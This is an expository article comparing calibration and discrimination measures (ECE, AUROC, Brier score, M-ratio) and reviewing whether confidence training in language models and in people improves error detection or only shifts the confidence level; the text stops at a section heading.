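# Does training improve a language model's knowledge of its own errors, or only its confidence level?

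## Two things a confidence report can get right

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of writing to produce text and answer questions. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so a user who cannot check them all would like to know how likely each answer is to be right. The model can state that likelihood along with the answer, as a number ("90% sure") or in words, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Developers can also train the model further to try to improve these estimates. Psychologists have collected the same sort of report from people for more than a century. They study it as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which here means judging whether one's own answer is right.

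Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and labels every answer "90% sure". Developers could improve this report in two ways. They could train the model to write 60% instead of 90%, which would match its accuracy but would not help the user tell which 40 answers are wrong. Or they could train it to put higher numbers on its right answers than on its wrong ones, which would show the user which answers are more likely to be wrong. Both changes can be described as "better confidence", and some of the most common scores improve with either.

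The confidence level is a speaker's average confidence across all its answers, right or wrong. A speaker is overconfident when that level is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence, so that 70% of the answers marked "70%" are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a speaker's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call the confidence level metacognitive bias and discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, describe bias and sensitivity as independent in theory, so someone with low confidence throughout may still be least confident on the answers they get wrong.

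### Four reporters with the same answers

Suppose four reporters, people or models, all give the same 100 answers, 60 of them right. Reporter A states 90% confidence in every answer, and Reporter B states 60%. Reporter C states 80% for 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 are right. Reporter D sorts the answers into the same two groups as C but states 95% for the first group and 90% for the second.

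Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ over bins b of [n(b)/N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in the bin, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. A has a single bin, with a gap of |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. B's gap and both of C's gaps are zero. D's gaps are 0.15 and 0.50, each on half the answers, so they average to 0.325.

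AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the usual convention that a tie counts as half:

AUROC = P(confidence of a right answer > confidence of a wrong answer) + ½ P(tie)

With 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, there are 2,400 pairs. For A and B, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, which means no discrimination. C has 40 right answers in the high group and 30 wrong ones in the low group, so 1,200 pairs are in the correct order. Another 1,000 are ties and 200 are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half, C's AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or 0.71. D has the same pairs, so its AUROC is also 0.71.

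The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

| Reporter | States | Confidence level | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% always | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% always | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| C | 80% or 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
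| D | 95% or 90% | 92.5% | 0.325 | 0.71 | 0.336 |

A and D have similar ECE and Brier scores, with D's slightly worse. But anyone who has D's track record can turn D into C by reading 95% as 80% and 90% as 40%. The best such adjustment to A turns it into B, because A gives every answer the same confidence and changing that number can't distinguish between its answers.

A strictly increasing relabelling f leaves AUROC unchanged, because f(c) is greater than f(c′) exactly when c is greater than c′, so every pair keeps its order and every tie stays a tie. ECE can change a great deal, as D's fall from 0.325 to zero shows. The proof requires f to keep distinct values distinct. Adding 20 points to every report and capping the result at 100% would merge some of the values at the top, and AUROC would then change.

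B shows the problem with relying on ECE alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same case, with an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Experiments have produced similar results. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens a model's probabilities by a constant factor. It cut ECE by lowering confidence on all questions together, but AUROC stayed unsatisfactory. In the same experiments, training on only a few labelled answers produced a low ECE with weak AUROC, apparently because the model had learned little beyond its average accuracy.

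Researchers disagree about which score should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, since a user who reads "90%" needs such answers to be right 90% of the time. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because a badly scaled signal may still rank the answers well. The user's need is a good argument for a finished product, but AUROC better shows what training has done to a model, because a lookup table can repair calibration afterwards but cannot add discrimination.

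Real models look more like D than like A. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence between 0 and 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The reports clustered at a few high numbers, with each model's three most common values making up between 78% and 92% of its reports. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and the two LLaMA-4 models gave 90 most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so the order of the reports still gave a fair amount of information about which answers were correct.

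### What the Brier score mixes together

The Brier score responds to calibration and to discrimination at once, and a split that Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, take over from the literature on probability forecasts shows in what proportions:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between each confidence value and the accuracy at that value, averaged over the answers. Resolution is the squared gap between the accuracy at each value and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it depends only on the answers.

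For C, calibration error is zero. Resolution is ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04, and 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives the 0.20 in the table. D has the same resolution because it forms the same groups. Its calibration error is ½(0.95 − 0.8)² + ½(0.90 − 0.4)² = 0.136, and 0.136 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives 0.336. Resolution is closely related to AUROC, but it doesn't depend on which group gets the higher confidence. If C's confidence levels were swapped, with 40% on the better group and 80% on the worse one, resolution would stay at 0.04 but AUROC would drop to 0.29.

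Going from A to B improves the Brier score by 0.09, and going from B to C improves it by a further 0.04. More than two thirds of the total improvement therefore comes from the easier step, which is reporting lower confidence on every answer. If a paper reports only that training lowered an overconfident model's Brier score, the most likely single explanation is a change in its overall confidence level.

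This matters because the Brier score doubles as a way to pay for confidence. Under the quadratic scoring rule a reporter who states confidence c earns

S = 1 − (y − c)²

for each answer, which is one minus that answer's contribution to the Brier score. Suppose the reporter's true chance of being right is p. The expected earnings are then

E[S] = 1 − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²]

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

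The reporter controls only c, and the last term is zero only when c equals p, so an honest report earns the most on average. Any rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. A small change to the rule can remove this property. If the payment were 1 − |y − c|, which uses the absolute gap instead of the squared one, and p were 0.6, an honest "60%" would earn 0.52 on average and a false "100%" would earn 0.60, so people would learn to exaggerate. Experimenters have paid people by the quadratic rule, and developers have used it as a reward when training models.

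Honesty in this sense doesn't require B to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If B can't, the honest report is 60% on everything, and the quadratic rule gives that report the best score B's knowledge allows. Extra knowledge would improve the score through the middle term, p(1 − p), which shrinks as the chance of being right on particular answers moves towards 0 or 1. So the rule does reward acquiring discrimination, but it rewards lowering the confidence level sooner and, in the example, more.

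### Three things that training could change

Better scores after training can come from three different changes, and a single experiment may mix them.

The simplest change training can make is a shift in confidence level. The model ranks its answers in the same order as before but reports different confidence levels for them, such as B where it used to report A, or C where it used to report D. A lookup table outside the model could convert the old levels to the new ones in the same way.

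Training can also improve how a model reports information it already holds. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. When users repeat 100 questions, it gives the same answer almost every time on 50 of them, but its answers vary on the other 50. If accuracy is 80% on the stable questions and 40% on the unstable ones, stability already indicates which answers are more likely to be right. Training the model to state higher confidence on the stable questions raises the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.5 to 0.71. Users can then better judge which answers to trust, although the model's processing distinguishes its errors no better than before.

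The most ambitious possibility is that training gives the model new information about its errors, so that something inside it separates right answers from wrong ones that nothing in it separated before. To distinguish this from better reporting of information the model already had, researchers need measures of confidence other than the number the model states, and several exist.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a measure of confidence without asking the model for one. Researchers usually correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the chosen letter. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability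 of "true". Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, relies on token probabilities but concedes that they measure fluency, which reflects the model's wording habits as well as the quality of the answer.

Self-consistency is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that match its most common answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but it does require running the model once for each repetition, and ten repetitions give only a coarse scale. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Another method trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.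 Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey such probes, which require access to the model's weights.

Confidence measured from a model's token probabilities often disagrees with the number the model states. Steyvers and Peters report that token-probability measures tend to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does, which they take as a sign of a gap between what a model represents and what it expresses. If that is right, training could improve the report without adding any knowledge. When Dai and Wang changed the permitted range from 0–100 to 60–100, the models' stated confidence still clustered near the top, which suggests that the number partly reflects a habit of writing certain numerals.

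Comparing the two readings gives a rough test of whether training added knowledge. If stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.60 before training and self-consistency on the same answers has 0.75, then new knowledge isn't needed to explain a rise in the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.74, because self-consistency had already reached 0.75. A rise to 0.85 would be stronger evidence of new knowledge, but not conclusive, since a good probe might have reached 0.85 on the untrained model. The comparison also assumes that the answers stayed the same, and training often changes them.

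### Why better answers can look like better self-knowledge

After training, a model may show a higher AUROC just because it gets more questions right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model how observers tell a signal from noise, explains how.

Picture a person who sees two boxes of dots and must judge which holds more. Each look leaves the person with some inner evidence, positive if it favours the right-hand box and negative if it favours the left. Noise spreads this evidence into two bell curves, one for trials where the right-hand box holds more and one for trials where the left-hand box does. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the task sensitivity d′:

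d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often a person answers "right" when the right-hand box holds more, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "right" when it does not. The function z turns each rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who is correct on 84% of both kinds of trial has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, which gives a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

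Suppose this person uses the distance of the evidence from zero as their confidence, which is the best anyone can do with that evidence. When d′ is zero, right answers are lucky guesses, and the evidence behind them looks just like the evidence behind wrong ones. As d′ grows, most errors happen when noise pushes the evidence just past zero, so errors cluster at low confidence and right answers spread out above them. AUROC therefore rises with accuracy, even though the person judges their own answers in the same way throughout. For someone with no preference for either box, it is 0.66 when 69% of answers are right, 0.80 when 84% are right and 0.90 when 93% are right.

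Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau published a correction for this in 2012. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, explains its central idea as taking the influence of task performance on confidence into account. The method treats each confidence rating as a threshold and finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it. The curve through these points is the one whose area is AUROC. For every value of d′ the theory predicts the curve that an ideal observer would produce, and meta-d′ is the value whose predicted curve best fits the observed ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual sensitivity gives a measure of discrimination relative to task skill:

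M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 0.7 means that the person's ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with 70% of the person's sensitivity. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance when more evidence arrives after the choice.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large datasets from human perception experiments. Three of the datasets, with 970 participants in total, contained both easy and hard trials. Going from hard to easy trials raised AUROC by 2.29 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and meta-d′ by 2.47, both very large effects for psychology. M-ratio fell by only 0.18, so the correction removed most of the effect of difficulty. However, M-ratio rose by 0.27 when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, compared with 0.51 for AUROC, and it becomes unstable when d′ is near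 zero. With 400 trials a day, its agreement from one day to another was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default, alongside other measures.

The same confound appears in language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC varied across tasks along with d′, while M-ratio did not differ significantly. In one comparison across models and tasks, Mistral-Medium-2508 on speech versus writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on sentiment.

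Unfortunately M-ratio does not carry over to most of the questions that people put to language models. It needs a choice between two alternatives, and a question such as "Who wrote this novel?" offers none. Cacioli shows what happens when researchers force the fit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio sits near 1 whatever the model is like. Dai and Wang compute their M-ratios in much this way, so their AUROC figures are the safer part of their results. Cacioli's substitute is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

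normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, and I is the mutual information between outcome and confidence. A and B score 0 on this measure, and C and D both score 0.13. The measure doesn't require a two-way choice, but it does require correct marking. An earlier version of Cacioli's study found a perfect inverse ranking, in which less accurate models had more informative confidence. However, the automatic marker had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because it failed on long answers. The perfect inverse ranking disappeared once Cacioli fixed the marking.

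The safest way to ensure that a rise in AUROC doesn't come from better answers is to design the training experiment so that accuracy is equal before and after training, or so that the answers stay fixed and only the confidence in them is trained. Rouault and colleagues give the same advice for comparisons between groups of people, where a difference in task skill can be mistaken for a deficit in metacognition.

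## Paying people for accurate confidence: a training study and its replication

Psychologists have tried to train people's confidence since at least the 1950s, with mixed results. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, suspected that task skill had often changed along with confidence in earlier experiments, which makes a change in discrimination hard to see. Motivation was another problem, since in a 1958 experiment the people who received feedback on their confidence also felt much more enthusiastic about taking part. Carpenter and colleagues held both skill and motivation steady and found that training improved discrimination. Three years later, another team fixed two flaws in the procedure, ran the training again, and found no improvement.

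### Eight sessions of scored confidence

Carpenter and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. On each trial, participants saw two images, chose the one with the brighter lines, and rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). Session 1 was a baseline test, sessions 2 through 9 were training sessions of 270 trials each, and session 10 repeated the baseline test. Sessions 1 and 10 also included a memory test that participants did not train on. They studied some images and then picked which of two images they had seen before.

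During training, participants received points every 27 trials. The 32 people in the control group earned points for perceptual performance, measured by how small a difference in brightness they could detect. The 29 people in the trained group earned points for their confidence ratings under the quadratic scoring rule, which gives the highest average score for honest reports. To apply the rule, the experimenters treated ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chances of being right.

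A program made the brightness task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes, which kept accuracy near 75%. M-ratio measures how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their mistakes, relative to their skill at the task. Because accuracy stayed about the same, a rise in M-ratio couldn't come from better answers.

The experimenters told participants that they could win a bonus, worth $1.40 in a training session, by outscoring a randomly chosen participant. The training relied on points and the hope of money, because the experimenters actually awarded the bonuses more or less at random. They did this so that both groups would earn the same and stay equally motivated.

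### Confidence rose more than discrimination

Task sensitivity stayed the same in both groups. The table gives the average change from session 1 to session 10 across the brightness and memory tests, in standard deviations of the individual changes. Each value is the square root of F/n, where F is the published test statistic and n is the number of people.

| Measure | Trained group | Control group |
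|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | +0.94 (p < .001) | −0.64 (p = .001) |
| Average confidence | +1.60 (p < .001) | no significant change (p = .06) |
| M-ratio | +0.48 (p = .015) | no significant change (p = .25) |

The trained group's change differed significantly from the control group's on all three measures (p = .011 for M-ratio and p < .001 for the other two).

Confidence level changed by far the most, and that change alone could have raised the quadratic score. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores an average of 0.64 per trial by rating every answer 2, and 0.81 by rating every answer 3. The case for better discrimination therefore depends on the effect on M-ratio, which was about a third as large as the effect on confidence.

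The same goes for the claim in the paper's title that the improvement was "domain-general". Carpenter and colleagues tested it with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none, and 0.1 means the reverse. For the quadratic score, the Bayes factor for a difference in improvement between the brightness and memory tests was 0.10, which is good evidence that the gain carried over to memory. For M-ratio it was 1.18 and for average confidence 0.59, so the data could not show whether either one carried over by itself.

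A later analysis suggests that the gain on the memory test came from people's general beliefs about their memory rather than from closer monitoring. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory*, modelled each confidence rating as a combination of how the particular memory felt and the person's prior belief about how good their memory is, and fitted the model to Carpenter and colleagues' memory data. After training, the trained group relied less on the feel of each memory (p = .025) and more on prior belief, while the control group didn't change. The difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = .089), so this is only a hint. But someone who relies more on a general belief will tend to give similar ratings to all their answers, which is an odd result for training meant to help people spot their errors.

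Carpenter and colleagues also found that average confidence jumped in session 2, the first day of training, and then stayed level. M-ratio seemed to climb more slowly, and its largest increase between consecutive sessions usually came later. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the early rise in confidence accounted for part of the later gain in M-ratio (p = .028). They suggest that participants first moved to higher ratings and then gradually learned to save the highest ones for correct answers.

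Higher ratings alone could have raised M-ratio. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues artificially shifted the session 1 ratings upwards and recalculated the scores. The quadratic score rose, as expected, but M-ratio fell, so a plain shift should have worked against their result. However, Rahnev's comparison of measures found that M-ratio rose when he recoded ratings to make people look more confident. The direction evidently depends on how the ratings are shifted, so simulating one kind of shift can't rule out that another kind raised M-ratio.

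### What else changed in session 2

In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) noticed that when training began in session 2, the trained group also started to earn rewards for their confidence, and the meaning of the confidence scale changed. In a public plan, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training* (de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues, 2020), the team identified both problems and argued that they were enough to explain the original result.

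In session 1 participants received their base pay but no points for confidence, and the prospect of a reward tends to make people more confident whether or not they have reason to be. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) showed this in two experiments with about 130 people each. Participants studied 60 words and predicted how likely they were to recall each one. Everyone earned money for recalling words, and half could also earn up to 5 cents per word for an accurate prediction. This extra payment raised the average prediction from 38% to 50% in one experiment and from 44% to 53% in the other. Recall didn't improve in either, so predictions that were well calibrated without the extra payment were overconfident with it.

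Discrimination improved in only one of the two experiments. Bröder and colleagues measured it with gamma, a rank correlation that is zero when predictions carry no information about recall. Gamma rose from 0.35 to 0.46 in the first experiment, but the rise from 0.34 to 0.38 in the second was not significant.

The payment rose in a straight line with the stated probability, so it was not a proper scoring rule and rewarded exaggeration. This probably doesn't explain the overconfidence, because participants forgot more words than they recalled. Exaggeration should therefore have moved more predictions to 0% than to 100% and lowered the average prediction.

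Other experiments had similar results for the confidence level. In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2022), confidence rose with the value of the incentive, but accuracy did not. Bröder and colleagues review earlier work in which possible gains raised confidence and possible losses lowered it. One of those studies also found slightly better discrimination, but a later study with the same method did not.

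Rewards could raise M-ratio without any learning. People may take more care over their ratings when they are rewarded for accuracy, in which case M-ratio would rise as soon as the rewards began and then stay level. Or the rewards may raise confidence, and the higher ratings may then inflate M-ratio because of how people use the scale.

This explanation has a difficulty, because session 10 carried no points either. Carpenter and colleagues compared two unrewarded sessions, so the effect of the rewards would have to last after the rewards stopped, as Rouy and colleagues think it did.

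The change of scale could have lasted more easily. With two images to choose from, a pure guess is right half the time, so in session 1 "very low confidence" naturally meant a 50% chance of being right, and the four ratings covered the range from 50% to 100%. But the scoring rule treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance, which means certainty that the chosen image was wrong. The experimenters explained this to the trained group at the start of session 2, but not to the control group. Session 10 had no fresh practice or questions about the scale, so nothing prompted the trained group to go back to the old meaning.

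The new meaning makes higher ratings the sensible choice. A guess rated 1 earns 0.50 on average, while a guess rated 2 or 3 earns 0.72. The best rating is 3 when the chance of being right is between 50% and 83%, and 4 when it is higher. Participants who always think their answer is at least 50% likely to be right can therefore stop using 1 and 2. Their average confidence then rises without any change in how much they know about their answers.

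M-ratio could also go up. To use four ratings, a person has to keep three boundaries in mind, such as how sure they must be to give a 4. These boundaries drift, so the same strength of evidence may get a 3 on one trial and a 4 on the next, which lowers M-ratio. Someone who uses only two ratings has just one boundary to keep steady. Rouy and colleagues add that the boundaries between high ratings appear to drift more than those between low ones, so merging the top categories would remove some of the worst noise. The ratings would then follow the evidence more closely, but only because the scale was easier to use.

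### The gain came before the training

Improvement from training should build up over the sessions. Rouy and colleagues checked this in the original data, which Carpenter and colleagues had shared. Between sessions 1 and 2, M-ratio rose significantly more in the trained group than in the control group (p = .035). The two groups' changes didn't differ significantly between sessions 2 and 10 (p = .40, Bayes factor 0.27), nor did they between sessions 2 and 9 (p = .49, Bayes factor 0.39).

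The rise in confidence was even more abrupt. The trained group's ratings were already higher in the first five trials of session 2 than in the last five trials of session 1, while the control group's showed no jump. Participants did not receive their first points of session 2 until after trial 27. By then they had read the new instructions and done ten practice trials with feedback, which is enough to learn to use the rating scale but hardly enough to learn to monitor one's own perception.

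The reanalysis isn't decisive. Bayes factors of 0.27 and 0.39 mean the data fit "no further gain" only about 3.7 and 2.6 times better than a further gain. Another test, comparing the two groups across sessions 2 to 9, gave a Bayes factor of 2.50, which is slight evidence for a real difference. The original data are compatible with a sudden jump plus a small gradual gain.

### The replication

Rouy and colleagues then ran the training again with both problems fixed. Participants earned rewards for accurate confidence in all ten sessions, including the first and last. The ratings 1 to 4 stood for 50%, 67%, 83% and 100% in both the instructions and the scoring. The images and most of the code were the same as before.

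This time, the change in M-ratio between sessions 1 and 10 was no larger in the new trained group than in the original control group. The Bayes factor was 0.17, meaning the data were about six times as probable if training had no effect on M-ratio as if it had one.

The replication also weakens the argument from timing. In the new group, too, the largest jump in M-ratio came after the largest jump in confidence, even though M-ratio showed no overall gain. The later jump is probably due to noise in M-ratio. If M-ratio varies randomly, its largest jump will on average fall near the middle of the ten sessions, whereas confidence has a real jump near the start.

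Of the two flaws, Rouy and colleagues lean towards blaming the rewards. If participants had followed the scales faithfully, their ratings should have been quite different in the two studies. A well-calibrated person with 75% accuracy would average about 3.25 on the original study's 0–100% scale and 2.5 on the replication's 50–100% scale. But the two rewarded groups had similar average confidence during sessions 2 to 9, and both were well above the control group. This suggests that the rewards led people to rate themselves highly and pay little attention to what the numbers meant. Rouy and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because it rests on a comparison of small groups from different studies.

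### How much 18 people can settle

The obvious weakness of the replication is its small size. Only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session were included in the analysis. Technical faults removed 19, another 11 dropped out, 11 scored too high or too low on one of the tasks, 9 failed questions about the instructions, and one gave nearly the same rating throughout.

The team planned for up to 100 participants and committed in advance to stop as soon as the Bayes factor went above 5 or below 0.2. It was below 0.2 at the first check, so the result did not come from checking repeatedly until they liked the answer. But Bayes factors vary widely in small samples, and a default Bayes factor like this one compares "no effect" with a wide range of possible effects, some of them large, so a small real effect can easily look like no effect.

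In the original study, the trained group's gain in M-ratio exceeded the control group's by about 0.7 standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on such a difference is about 0.6 in either direction with 18 people in one group and 32 in the other. A result near zero therefore just about rules out an effect as large as the original one, but not an effect half that size.

Rouy and colleagues also recruited no new control group. They compared their trained group with the 32 control participants from the original study, who had taken part years earlier and had earned no reward for their performance in session 1. Because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, differences between the samples could hide a training effect or produce a false one.

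A third limit, which Rouy and colleagues acknowledge, is that M-ratio may have reached a ceiling early on. In session 1 it was somewhat higher in the new group than in the original trained group (p = .11), perhaps because the new group was already earning rewards. But if rewards alone can raise M-ratio that much on the first day, they could also explain the original study's jump between sessions 1 and 2, without any effect of training.

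The two studies are strong evidence that scoring people's confidence changes their confidence level almost immediately. They don't show that it improves discrimination. The original evidence for an improvement comes from comparing sessions that differed in more than training, and the better-controlled experiment found none. A modest improvement is still possible, but claiming one would require new evidence.

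The wider literature adds little evidence. *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, pooled 46 articles on interventions ranging from meditation to classroom teaching. The average effect on M-ratio and similar measures was fairly large, at 0.62 standard deviations, but it came from only five studies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.07. For measures of discrimination that don't correct for task skill, the average effect was 0.33 and not significant. The full set of results also showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures.

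A proper test would assign people to the two groups at random, reward them from the first session, and use the same confidence scale throughout. It would also need to be much larger than either study. It would take about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the effect size Rouy and colleagues assumed when planning their sample.

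## Trial-by-trial feedback in people: why the results disagree

In both of the paid training studies, people saw a score only after a block of trials, so they couldn't tell which of their ratings had been too high. Telling people after every answer whether it was right gives them much more to learn from, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this helps them recognise their errors. In the largest experiment, it improved calibration but not discrimination, while in a set of much smaller ones it improved both.

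### Two experiments with 518 people

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, ran two experiments on a perceptual task with 518 adults in total. About half learned after each trial whether they had been right, and the rest received no feedback. Haddara and Rahnev wanted to decide between two theories of how feedback works. Feedback might strengthen correct responses automatically, which would improve performance directly, or it might only give people information they can use to change their strategy on purpose.

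Haddara and Rahnev found that feedback changed neither perceptual sensitivity nor metacognitive sensitivity, even after seven days of training. It did reduce response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence, and it improved the calibration of people's confidence. They conclude that feedback helps by letting people adjust their strategies.

Confidence level is easier to learn because it only requires people to know their overall accuracy, which is a single number. At 75% accuracy, they can estimate that number to within about 8.5 points either way from 100 trials of feedback. Someone who has been reporting 90% can see the mistake and correct it. To discriminate better between right and wrong answers, they would need to find a cue that differs between the two at the moment of answering and that they aren't already using. Hearing "wrong" afterwards doesn't supply such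 a cue, and the outcome of each trial is partly chance.

The negative result is hard to dismiss because the study was large. With its two experiments combined, two groups of about 259 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as a quarter of a standard deviation.

Other experiments fit the same pattern. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, perceptual skill and confidence rose together over training, while metacognitive sensitivity didn't change significantly. *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback* measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on each trial of a memory task. The gap was smaller in the feedback group than in the control group during four of the six practice sessions. The groups didn't differ in the tests before and after practice, when nobody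 received feedback, so the advantage seems to have lasted only while feedback was given.

These tasks differ greatly from the questions people ask a language model. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used a more similar task in *Training for Calibration* (1980). People answered general-knowledge questions, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and received detailed feedback after each session of 200 questions. Their calibration improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over to only some of the other tasks in the study.

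### Six small experiments that found learning

In *Improving metacognitive ability with practice*, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier experiments had made the confidence judgment too easy to leave room for improvement. They ran six experiments with 46 people in total. In most, participants decided whether a pattern leaned clockwise or counterclockwise and then reported high or low confidence. High confidence earned more than low confidence if the answer was correct, but brought a penalty if it was wrong.

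To make the confidence judgment harder, Boundy-Singer and colleagues varied the contrast of the patterns. A faint pattern gives less reliable evidence than a sharp one, so to know how far to trust an answer, a person has to judge how reliable the evidence is as well as which answer it supports. Judging reliability is harder with six levels of contrast than with two.

Their measure of monitoring comes from a model of how people form confidence. In the model, a person compares the evidence V with a decision boundary C and divides the distance by an estimate of how noisy the evidence is:

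confidence = |V − C| / σ̂

The person reports high confidence when the result exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and the evidence lies 2 units from the boundary. If the pattern is sharp and the noise is 1 unit, confidence is 2 and the person reports "high". If the pattern is faint and the noise is 2 units, confidence is only 1 and the right report is "low". But someone who underestimates the faint pattern's noise as 1 unit will report "high" for that pattern too.

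The estimate σ̂ varies from trial to trial around the true noise. The model's key parameter is the size of this variation, which Boundy-Singer and colleagues call meta-uncertainty, or uncertainty about one's own uncertainty. When it is lower, confidence follows the reliability of the evidence more closely. The researchers let meta-uncertainty change over the course of an experiment and compared its values on the first and last trials.

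Four of the experiments used the same basic task and differed in the number of contrasts or in when people saw their earnings:

| Contrast levels | When people saw their earnings | Median change in meta-uncertainty | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | after every trial | −4.90 | < .01 |
| 2 | after every trial | −0.59 | .13 |
| 6 | after every 50 trials | −1.19 | .03 |
| 6 | never | −0.11 | .23 |

Monitoring improved most when the confidence judgment was hard and people saw the result immediately. The evidence that anyone improved is stronger than the evidence about why. *Improving Meta-Cognition with Practice* (G P, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, reports that meta-uncertainty fell in 27 of 38 people, with a median fall of 83%. But each experiment had only about eight participants. The difference between six contrasts and two was not significant (p = .12), and the two comparisons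 of feedback timing were borderline (p = .05 each). A standard correction for three comparisons would require p-values below .017.

The remaining two experiments, which used noisy tilted patterns and visual textures, also weaken the case for immediate feedback. Participants saw their earnings after every trial, and the medians were −1.19 and −1.20. Boundy-Singer and colleagues count these results as successful learning, yet they describe a result of −1.19 as weak when feedback came every 50 trials.

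It's also hard to say how much an improvement of 4.90 matters. When a person's estimate of the noise is mostly guesswork, making it somewhat less variable will hardly change their reports. A large drop in variability from a very high starting value may therefore do less to help people find errors than a small drop from a low one.

### Whether M-ratio missed the learning

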